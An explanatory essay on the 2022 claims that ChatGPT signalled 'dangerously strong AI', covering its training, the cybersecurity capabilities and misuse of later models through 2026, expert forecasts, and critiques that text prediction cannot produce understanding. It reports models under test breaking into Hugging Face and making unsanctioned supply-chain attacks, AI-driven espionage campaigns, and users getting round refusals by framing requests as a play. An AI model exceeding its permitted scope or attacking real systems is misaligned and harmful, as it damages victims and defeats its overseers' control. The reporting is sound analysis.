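# Claims in late 2022 that ChatGPT was close to dangerously strong AI, and how experts divided over them

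## ChatGPT and what was said about it in December 2022

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that holds written conversations. The San Francisco company OpenAI released it to the public on 30 November 2022. Three days later Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter (now X) that "dangerously strong AI" was not far off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly agreed the same day. Some researchers thought that programs of this kind had basic limits, and experts have argued over the question ever since.

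### How ChatGPT worked

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or word fragment. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and a little on words such as "located".

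Training starts from human-written text. At each position, a computer compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then shifts the parameters slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. If p is the probability the model gave to the actual token, training lowers the average of −log p over the whole collection of text. This quantity is large when p is near 0 and close to zero when p is near 1. To write, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did only this in its original form. James Vincent wrote in The Verge that it "simply predicts what text follows any given string of words".

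A model trained only to predict text is poor at conversation. It may follow a question with three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI therefore took a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022, and tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI (2022) described this process in its launch announcement.

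For the first step, people whom OpenAI calls AI trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI converted the examples it had collected for InstructGPT, a sibling model trained to follow instructions, into dialogue and mixed them with the new conversations. The model then learned to predict this material much as it had learned to predict its earlier training text, and so learned to respond with answers.

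In the second step, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, chose one of the chatbot's messages at random, had the model produce several alternatives to it, and asked trainers to rank them by quality. It used the rankings to build a reward model, a second network that scores a reply by how well a trainer would probably rate it. OpenAI then adjusted the chatbot so that its replies scored higher, using Proximal Policy Optimization, an algorithm that keeps each adjustment small. It repeated this cycle several times.

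The score measures human approval rather than truth, and OpenAI openly acknowledged the consequence. The first limitation it listed was that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", which most writers now call hallucination. The company gave three reasons why this would be hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. The trainers' examples could also mislead the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, while trainers write from their own knowledge. For example, if a trainer supplies an obscure poet's birth date that the model never learned, the model learns from the example to produce a date anyway.

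ChatGPT was also wordy, because its trainers preferred long answers that looked thorough. It could claim not to know something, then answer correctly when the question was rephrased slightly. It sometimes complied with harmful requests, though OpenAI had tried to make it refuse them. OpenAI offered it free as a "research preview" and asked users to report problems, with a contest that paid up to $500 in credits.

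### Why it felt new

On Thursday 1 December, the day after ChatGPT's release, Altman wrote that there had been "a lot more demand" than expected, BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported. By Sunday night he was saying that it had more than one million users, according to Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT*. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation records him adding that GPT-3 had taken nearly 24 months to reach that number, and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, more than two months.

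These were the company's own counts of people who had tried a free product, and they are weak evidence of regular use. Figures for the following weeks are less reliable. New Atlas' *ChatGPT* (2023) repeated a popular estimate of more than 100 million users in the first two months. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) traced that number to a firm that estimates web traffic from partial data. He put more trust in a New York Times report of more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day, which cited two people with knowledge of the figures. Even the lower estimate represents extraordinary growth. Willison also noted from the same report that OpenAI had released ChatGPT mainly to keep other companies from upstaging it.

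The technology behind ChatGPT predated the excitement about it. The technology site The Decoder judged, in *OpenAI founder warns against ChatGPT use for important matters*, that ChatGPT's text and code were about as good as what GPT-3.5 had produced since early 2022 and GPT-3 since 2020. This probably overstates GPT-3's quality, but the broad point is right, since OpenAI said GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022. Months before ChatGPT, Google had presented its own large language models, PaLM and the dialogue system LaMDA, but had kept them off the market, partly out of concern about invented facts and prejudice. Meta had shown Galactica, a model for scientific text, and scientists had protested over its reliability.

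Before ChatGPT, few people outside the field had used anything comparable. In *ChatGPT has given everyone a glimpse at AI's astounding progress* (2022), Kelsey Piper, who covered AI risk for the news site Vox, wrote that anyone had been able to try GPT-3, but the site was relatively inaccessible and full of confusing settings. She called Meta's public chatbot, Blenderbot, "really, really dumb".

ChatGPT removed those obstacles with a free web page and a box to type in. The tuning mattered as much as the page. The Decoder attributed the amazement to ChatGPT almost always seeming to understand its users, even when their instructions were sloppy. Kevin Roose, technology columnist of the New York Times, observed in *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT* (2022) that ChatGPT could also use what a person had told it earlier, while most chatbots treated each request as a blank slate.

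The astonishment of that first week is therefore evidence of how far public knowledge had fallen behind the laboratories, and only weak evidence of a sudden leap in their work. Millions of people were seeing about three years of progress at once. Whether the level they found justified their astonishment is a separate question, and the early statements differ a good deal in what they claim about it.

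### The statements in order

In his first remarks about ChatGPT, on 30 November, Altman called it an early demonstration with "a lot of limitations", VentureBeat reported, but he expected more capable successors. Without giving dates, he said there would soon be assistants that talk, answer questions and give advice, later "something that goes off and does tasks for you", and eventually something that goes off and discovers new knowledge.

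Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, an early backer of Airbnb and Stripe, commented on the reaction to ChatGPT on 2 December. He was connected to OpenAI through Altman, who had been president of Y Combinator before he took charge of OpenAI. Sydney Business Insights' *The ChatGPT chatbot is blowing people away with its writing skills* (2022) quotes Graham as being struck both by how many people the program had amazed and by who they were. "These are not people who get excited by every shiny new thing," he wrote. "Clearly something big is happening."

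Graham inferred that the program was important from the kind of people it had impressed. That is a reasonable first step for someone who trusts those people, but it doesn't explain what they had noticed. His post made no claim about danger or general intelligence. Others in the industry also thought the program was important. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, wrote of "a glimmer of how everything is going to be different", and Piper heard "This is big" from several people who had earlier been sceptical of AI.

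On 2 December, while comparing AI with the work of his brain-implant company Neuralink, Musk complained that nobody oversaw AI, as Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT Generated Elon Musk Tweet* later recorded. The dispute took its wording from his post the next day: "ChatGPT is scary good. We are not far from dangerously strong AI." The business magazine Fortune (2022) reproduced the post and dated it 3 December. Musk did not say what would make an AI dangerously strong, how soon he expected one, or which feature of ChatGPT had persuaded him.

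Musk had co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others in 2015, when it was a nonprofit, and was among its first financial backers. He left the board in 2018, citing a possible conflict of interest with Tesla, his car company. Fortune (2023) reported a less friendly version, in which Musk proposed to take control of OpenAI himself so that it could catch up with Google, the other founders refused, and he left and dropped a large planned donation. By December 2022 he also owned Twitter, where the exchange took place, and he put OpenAI's access to Twitter's database "on pause", according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT, Safety in Artificial Intelligence, and Elon Musk*. In July 2023 he launched a competitor, xAI.

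Musk also used the word "danger" for risks other than AI's strength. In an exchange quoted by Fortune (2023), Altman complained in December that people coaxed racist and sexist replies out of the chatbot and then took offence at them. Musk replied on 16 December with an attack on content filters: "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly". His concern was dishonesty in a chatbot's answers. By July 2026 Musk was writing "We are in the Singularity", as Fortune (2026) reported, using a common name for the point at which machines pass human abilities.

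Altman replied to the "dangerously strong" post on the day it appeared, and New Atlas embedded his reply in full. He wrote "i agree on being close to dangerously strong AI" and qualified this with "in the sense of an AI that poses e.g. a huge cybersecurity risk". He also discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. "i think we could get to real AGI in the next decade," he wrote, and concluded that "we have to take the risk of that extremely seriously too".

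Altman agreed outright that AI posing a great risk to computer security was close. He said only that AGI *could* arrive within ten years, which makes it a real possibility but gives no particular probability. He also did not define AGI. The journalist who had interviewed him in 2019 described it as machine intelligence that solves problems as well as a human does, in an article the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Is ChatGPT a 'virus that has been released into the wild'?*

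Altman had expressed this belief before ChatGPT's launch. In 2019, when the news site TechCrunch asked him how OpenAI would make money, he said the company had no idea. It planned to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn investors a return. He conceded that people might laugh, but said it was what he believed.

On 10 December, a week after his reply to Musk, Altman tried to temper the enthusiasm for ChatGPT. He wrote that it was "incredibly limited" but did some things well enough to give people "a misleading impression of greatness". He added, "It's a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now." He recommended it for creative inspiration, advised against using it for factual queries, and said its robustness and truthfulness still needed work. VentureBeat read the posts as a response to ten days of hype and mounting criticism. The Decoder said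 they might be partly false modesty or a clever way to manage expectations, but were also true.

This warning, posted on 10 December, is consistent with Altman's reply to Musk on 3 December. The warning described the program people were using, which got facts wrong, while the reply described systems he expected later. Altman linked the two by calling ChatGPT "a preview of progress". That link depends on whether ChatGPT was a good guide to later systems, a question he addressed in another post with the advice to "trust the exponential".

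Later in December he returned to the long-term future of AI in a thread. In its best-known sentence, quoted in a press article reposted as *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), he wrote that "There will be scary moments as we move towards AGI-level systems", predicted "significant disruptions", and called the benefits "so amazing that it's well worth overcoming the great challenges to get there". Some accounts place the thread before the warning of 10 December, but The Decoder's report on it, *More OpenAI advances to make ChatGPT seem like a "boring toy"*, says the warning had already been made.

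In the same thread, Altman also argued for releasing imperfect systems. He wrote that nobody could get AI right "with no contact with reality", so OpenAI would let people use its models, correct them quickly, and try to make its mistakes "while the stakes are low". He predicted that future systems would make ChatGPT look like a boring toy. The policy is coherent if the stakes stay low for long enough, which depends on how soon the scary moments come.

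Readers had some reason to discount such claims. In early 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an earlier language model, saying it was too dangerous to publish because people might use it to flood the internet with fake news. The company then released it in stages. According to The Decoder, the feared consequences apparently did not occur, and competitors were releasing similar models anyway. This was the most obvious precedent in 2022, although it did not show that later warnings were wrong.

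### How reporters and doubters received it

Roose's column appeared in the New York Times on 5 December, two days after the exchange between Musk and Altman. He called ChatGPT "quite simply, the best AI chatbot ever released to the general public", but he also described its failures. It gave wrong answers even to seemingly simple mathematical problems, and users got round its refusals by asking for the forbidden material as a scene from a play. The same day, the moderators of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because users had posted large numbers of incorrect ones.

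Roose thought ChatGPT might be anything from the beginning of the end of office work to a handy tool for students and jokers until something better replaced it. He was most unsettled that OpenAI had a stronger model, GPT-4, on the way. On his podcast that week, he said that people in Silicon Valley who worked on AI talked about GPT-4 "like it's magic". Outsiders could not check this hearsay about an unreleased system, but it helps explain why well-connected people reacted to more than ChatGPT itself.

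Skeptics also spoke up from the first days. On 1 December, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, published an essay asking how GPT could be "so brilliant one minute and so breathtakingly dumb the next". Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* lists it among the early coverage. The other prominent critics were Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. All three doubted, for different reasons, that learning to predict text would lead to understanding. In The Atlantic, the writer Ian Bogost argued that ChatGPT was less clever than it looked. The New York Times' *ChatGPT is Social Media's Newest Star* recommended his piece directly after Roose's.

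Piper agreed with much of the doubters' description of ChatGPT. She called it a "totally untrustworthy conversation partner" and said it made up nonsense and turned evasive on any controversial topic. But she drew a different conclusion, because she expected many of the flaws to go away with more research, perhaps within months. She also knew why people might ignore the industry's predictions, since every start-up promises to change the world and AI had been through several rounds of high hopes and disappointment. Still, she concluded from ChatGPT that behind the hype and the fear there was "at least a little — and maybe a lot — of substance".

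Piper's article brought the exchange between Musk and Altman to a wide readership. She introduced the two posts by saying that the leading companies aimed to surpass humans in every respect, with "a real chance of wiping us out if things go wrong". In that context, Musk's "dangerously strong" sounds like a remark about human extinction. Piper rightly described Altman's answer as "qualified agreement", but the qualification was large, since the danger he agreed was close was a risk to computer security.

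## What "dangerously strong" could mean, and whether AI became a serious cybersecurity risk

The exchange between Musk and Altman could be read in at least three ways, and people who argued over it did not always have the same reading in mind. The first is that ChatGPT itself was dangerous. The second is that its successors would soon be dangerous in a particular field, such as attacks on computer systems. The third, and most ambitious, is that AGI would arrive within ten years, by December 2032. Each claim needs different evidence, so a person can accept any one of them and reject the others.

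### What the posts support

The posts give little support to the idea that ChatGPT was already dangerous. Musk called it "scary good", but he described dangerously strong AI as something we were "not far from", which implies it had not yet arrived. Altman rejected the idea in February 2023, when he wrote that current AI tools "aren't very scary", though the world was "potentially not that far away from potentially scary ones", as Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman frets over 'potentially scary' A.I. tools*.

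Later tests of hacking skill support his view. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that has tracked these skills since 2023, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, was older than those models. Phone scammers did use AI in those months to clone the voices of people's relatives and ask for money, according to Mollman (2023) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns*. But their tools imitated speech, so the scams are little evidence of the risk from a program that writes text.

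Altman's reply was about ChatGPT's successors, and because he wrote "e.g.", it may also have covered dangers other than hacking. In March 2023, the week OpenAI launched GPT-4, he told ABC News that he was particularly worried about large-scale disinformation. He added that the models were getting better at writing code and "could be used for offensive cyberattacks".

Musk's post did not mention AGI, and the decade Altman allowed for it has six years left. The four years of evidence so far can therefore test only the claim about computer security.

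### Danger without generality

A system can be dangerous without being general. For example, a program might only find flaws in software and write exploits, which are working ways to take advantage of those flaws. Nobody would call it AGI, because it couldn't draft a letter or plan a holiday. It could still do great harm in the wrong hands, because hospitals, banks and power grids run on software.

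In December 2022, ChatGPT attempted almost any written task but did few of them reliably. This made it a poor source of medical advice, but unreliability is less of an obstacle to attackers, who can try many targets and need only one success. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of working, an attacker who tries 30 targets will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Real attempts are not independent, since one good defence may stop them all, and repetition does not help a program whose chance of success is close to zero. ChatGPT was harmless to a well-run network because it lacked skill, so a more skilled successor could be dangerous even if it was still unreliable.

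A system that can do any desk job but no physical work is a harder case. It is AGI if the definition covers only mental work, but not if it covers every kind of work. Under either definition it would have dangerous abilities, because it could do security research, which is a desk job, along with anything an attacker does at a keyboard. A less general system could also be dangerous.

In practice, language models' general ability and the specific dangers they pose have grown together. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at hacking to release widely. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill in coding and reasoning. So it was reasonable in 2022 to treat broad improvement in language models as a warning about specific dangers. But treating a dangerous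 model as a sign that AGI is near needs a further argument.

### What "not far" commits a speaker to

Musk gave no date, so his post will never be plainly false. If dangerous AI had first appeared in 2040, he could have said that 18 years is a short time in the history of technology. Altman was slightly more specific. He called AI with a huge cybersecurity risk "close" and, in the same post, said AGI was possible in the next decade. "Close" most naturally means sooner than that, so on a fair reading he would have been wrong if AI with that level of cybersecurity risk had not appeared by about 2030.

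Closeness also depends on how long people need to prepare. Altman argued in February 2023 that institutions needed time to work out what to do and that regulation would be slow. If a country needs five years to replace its oldest software and pass new laws, a danger four years away is close in practice. "Not far" is useful in this sense only if the speaker says what preparation is needed and how long it takes, which neither man did.

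"Huge risk" has a similar problem, because a large chance of harm can exist for years without a disaster. In December 2023, OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for handling dangerous abilities. Its thresholds are easier to argue about. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) defines "High" capability as the ability either to develop working remote exploits against well-defended systems, using flaws unknown to the software's makers, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants that aim at real-world effects.

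OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the stricter "Critical" threshold. A model meets it if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them, all without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. These definitions specify what evidence would count, but they are not a neutral standard, because OpenAI wrote them after Altman's post and judges its own models against them.

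### What the models can do

For more than two years after ChatGPT's release, the evidence supported people who thought the warning was exaggerated. The AI Security Institute tests models with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system to retrieve hidden data. No model completed any of its expert-level exercises before April 2025.

The scores OpenAI reported on similar exercises then rose quickly, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. In December 2025 OpenAI warned that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. Allan Liska, a threat analyst at the security company Recorded Future, told SC Media that it was "important to not overhype the threats". His remark is compatible with OpenAI's scores, because he was mainly talking about what attackers were doing with AI, while the scores measured what OpenAI's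 models could do.

Four months later Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises. The AI Security Institute also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network was small, weakly protected and had nobody defending it. The model also started with access to the network and was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

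The AI Security Institute has also estimated time horizons for hacking. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success, with a limit on how much text the model could process per task. In November 2025 the institute estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, which would mean a little less than a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which would mean nearly a sixfold increase. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

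These figures are less reliable for the most capable models. Only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12, so the test was nearly too easy to measure the newest models. The human times for many tasks are also experts' estimates. The direction of the trend is much more certain than its exact rate.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview drew the same kind of suspicion that OpenAI had faced over GPT-2. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had been released without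 causing a catastrophe.

The research group Epoch AI examined the dispute in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of them measuring skill at writing exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some comparisons that had shown the two models level used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

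Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at *finding* flaws. In May 2026, reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools. I read this as a limit on one part of Anthropic's claim, since the independent tests found the large advance in exploit writing.

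The models kept improving through the summer. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a then-unreleased model, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 December the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, which is better protected than The Last Ones and was built without a deliberate way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

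GPT-6.2 Astra hacked a test network in all 12 of its attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A member of the public using the released version would face all the obstacles the test removed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

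Safeguards of this kind work only while a company controls access to its model. If hacking ability comes largely from general coding skill, as Anthropic believes it does in Mythos Preview, leaving cyberattack material out of a model's training would probably remove only part of that ability.

### What harm has followed

Evidence that AI has caused harm in cyberattacks is more limited than evidence that it could, and much of it comes from companies that sell AI. The first major case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that the group had used its Claude models against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people made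 perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The model sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, but the attackers still broke into a small number of the organisations.

Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored each account on the user's intentions and skill, the model's contribution and the possible damage. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse. Most users wanted help preparing attacks, and only 54 used a model to move through a network they had already entered.

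By the following autumn there were many more known victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic linked the group to the Russian state. Extortionists stole millions of payment card records from a technology provider and, in a separate theft, data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such attacks are. Anthropic also cannot say how many would have happened without AI.

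The attackers all used generally available models that were weaker than Anthropic's strongest, so the harm so far is a poor guide to what the strongest could do without restrictions. If a warning leads companies to withhold a model and repair software, the absence of a catastrophe, which the sceptics cite, may mean either that the precautions worked or that the danger was small to begin with.

One incident involved no criminal. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its own models, under test with reduced safeguards, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part alongside a stronger unreleased model, later failed every attempt at the Zero Energy simulation, so a model that fails a hard simulation may still be harmful outside it. Other developers had similar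 accidents, and the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) mentions attacks on real targets by systems that testers had asked only to complete an evaluation.

Total losses from cybercrime are weak evidence of AI's effect. Losses from online crime reported to the FBI roughly doubled, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, but that total covers every kind of online fraud and does not separate out losses due to AI. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026) estimates worldwide losses at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On the central estimate, a 20% increase due to AI would add $100 billion a year, enough to meet common definitions of a catastrophe, but economists might struggle to detect it because the interval is so wide.

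AI has helped defenders too. By June 2026 Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations to the programme, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But attackers can still exploit a flaw until someone repairs it and every user installs the repair. In August more than 100 technology companies warned in an open letter that AI-enabled attacks would become widespread within months. The OECD's *Tech Giants Warn of Surge in AI-Driven Cyberattacks, Urge Global Cyber Defense* (2026) classes the warning as a hazard, its term for plausible future harm.

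### What forecasters expect

Altman has repeated the warning and made it more specific. In April 2026 he told the news site Axios that a "world-shaking" cyberattack was "totally possible" within the next 12 months, as Gülen (2026) reported in *Sam Altman warns of imminent "world-shaking" cyberattack risk*. He was especially concerned about powerful models that anyone can download. This time he gave a time frame, but he said only that an attack was possible and gave no probability, so his claim won't have been wrong if none happens by April 2027.

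The Forecasting Research Institute collects probability estimates through a series of surveys called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Respondents estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

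Experts and superforecasters did not think such an event was imminent. If it happens at all, they gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of 16 to 18% by 2031 and 31 to 35% by 2035.

The panel thought AI was far less likely to cause a much larger disaster, killing more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period, though its estimates depended heavily on the speed of progress. If progress is slow, so that AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures were 1% and 10%.

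Cybercrime forecasts varied less. Experts expected losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. About half of the increase they expected with rapid progress would also occur with slow progress.

A panel of 272 experts convened by researchers at MIT was more pessimistic. It judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, as IDM reported in *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would exceed 85%. They surely overlap, which lowers the figure, and the panel also counted severe damage to democracy or privacy as catastrophic. Even so, the two surveys are hard to reconcile, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either, though neither group thought the danger negligible.

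### Right but early, or too vague to be right

The case for Altman is that the kind of danger he named appeared. Within four years, models could take over simulated company networks unaided, spies and criminals had used weaker models against real victims, and his company could not rule out that a model had reached its highest risk threshold. This all happened well within the decade he had allowed for AGI. Critics were right that ChatGPT invented facts, but that flaw did not stop its successors from becoming useful to attackers.

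He was early if "close" meant a year or two. Anyone who expected serious AI attacks in 2023 or 2024 because of the post would have been wrong. ChatGPT was also weak evidence for the forecast. The institute's faster trend begins with the reasoning models of late 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, and few people could have predicted them from ChatGPT.

Musk's claim is more open to the objection of vagueness than Altman's. Musk specified neither a danger nor a date, so almost any bad news about AI would seem to confirm his post and no good news could refute it. Altman's claim was less vague because it named a field, cybersecurity, and a decade of models that could not hack would have counted against it. But he left "huge" undefined. He was right by 2026 if the test is what models can do, but the question is open if the test is damage on a national or global scale.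 A forecaster who had predicted in 2022 that an AI would take over a simulated company network by the end of 2026 would deserve more credit than either man.

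## The argument that predicting text cannot produce understanding

If Marcus, Bender and LeCun were right that predicting text cannot produce understanding, the much better successors Altman expected would need a different method. Their reasons differ, so a good reply to one may not answer the other two.

### Marcus: a mimic that mixes up its facts

By 1 December, users had shared dozens of GPT's failures. In one, it wrote that churros (sticks of fried dough) are suited to surgery because their compact size allows greater precision and control. In *How come GPT can seem so brilliant one minute*, Marcus used this answer to explain how a program could sound so sensible while being so wrong.

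A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. This makes the model good at swapping in synonyms and related phrases. Marcus guessed that churros fall into a group of small things, along with forceps, baseballs and grasshoppers. People have written, correctly, that some small things help a surgeon work precisely, but the model attaches that property to churros. Marcus called the link between a thing and its properties a "binding". GPT, which he called "the king of pastiche", sometimes loses track of these bindings.

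One bad answer doesn't establish a limit in principle, so Marcus needed the stronger premise that reliable knowledge depends on rules that hold in every case and that networks of this kind never fully master such rules. For example, for all countries A and B, if A won more games than B, then A is the better candidate for the country that won the most. Someone who understands this rule can apply it to two made-up countries. A system that has only absorbed examples may answer correctly about famous teams but fail on unfamiliar ones. Marcus had made this premise the central claim of his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*.

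Some evidence supported this argument. *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things*, an essay by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, cited a finding that language models do arithmetic more accurately with numbers that are common in their training text, such as 24, than with less common ones, such as 23. A general rule for addition would work equally well for both. ChatGPT also could not reliably count to four or put the events of a story in order. Marcus and Davis called such mistakes "inevitable" in a system trained to produce one plausible word after another.

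"Inevitable" is too strong, because training rewards a network for correct predictions however it makes them. Plenty of text contains sums, league tables and stories in which the next word depends on getting a relation right, and a network that computes the relation will predict such text better than one that swaps similar words. Training therefore pushes the network towards learning the rule, though it may never fully learn it. ChatGPT's errors showed that it had not learned certain rules, but did not prove that its successors never would. Later that month, Marcus made seven predictions about GPT-4, which were a fairer test of his view.

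A second reply compares language models with people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) accepts that the models often lack "role-filler independence", the ability to handle a relation in the same way whatever things it relates, which is close to what Marcus had in mind. But people's everyday reasoning falls short in some of the same ways. If people understand the world despite these lapses, the lapses alone cannot prove that a model understands nothing, though they still matter to anyone who needs the right answer.

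### Bender: form without meaning

Bender's objection is about what the training data leave out, so improving the network would not address it. In *Climbing towards NLU*, a paper on natural language understanding, Bender and Koller (2020) distinguished form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They defined it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, the purpose someone uses the expression for. Understanding means working out i from e. For example, a person who hears "Open the window!" understands it by working out that the speaker wants somebody to open a particular window.

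Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. Its training data contains many expressions but none of the intents behind them, so they concluded that it has no way to learn how expressions and intents are related.

They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. O, a very intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but is excellent at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

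O handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to send in response to similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has some sticks and begs for help making a weapon, and O can't give her any useful help. GPT-2 generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller typed in a similar plea.

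The argument covers fewer systems than people often suppose. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from data in which people have labelled how two sentences are related. They argued that a model trained only on Java programs could not learn what the programs do, but that many collections of code include tests stating the correct output for a given input, which would give a suitably equipped learner "partial grounding". OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on people's rankings of its answers as well as on text prediction. Rankings carry some information about what people want, though very little about physical objects. Later developers added images, and code that the model could run, so the argument does not limit those systems even if it is sound.

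The premise that form contains too little information is also open to dispute. What people write about coconuts depends partly on how coconuts behave, so patterns in the words carry some of the structure of the world. Bender and Koller agreed that models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning, but thought that O would have to memorise infinitely many replies to answer everything new that A might say. This overlooks generalisation, which is why a child who has learned to add does not need to memorise every sum.

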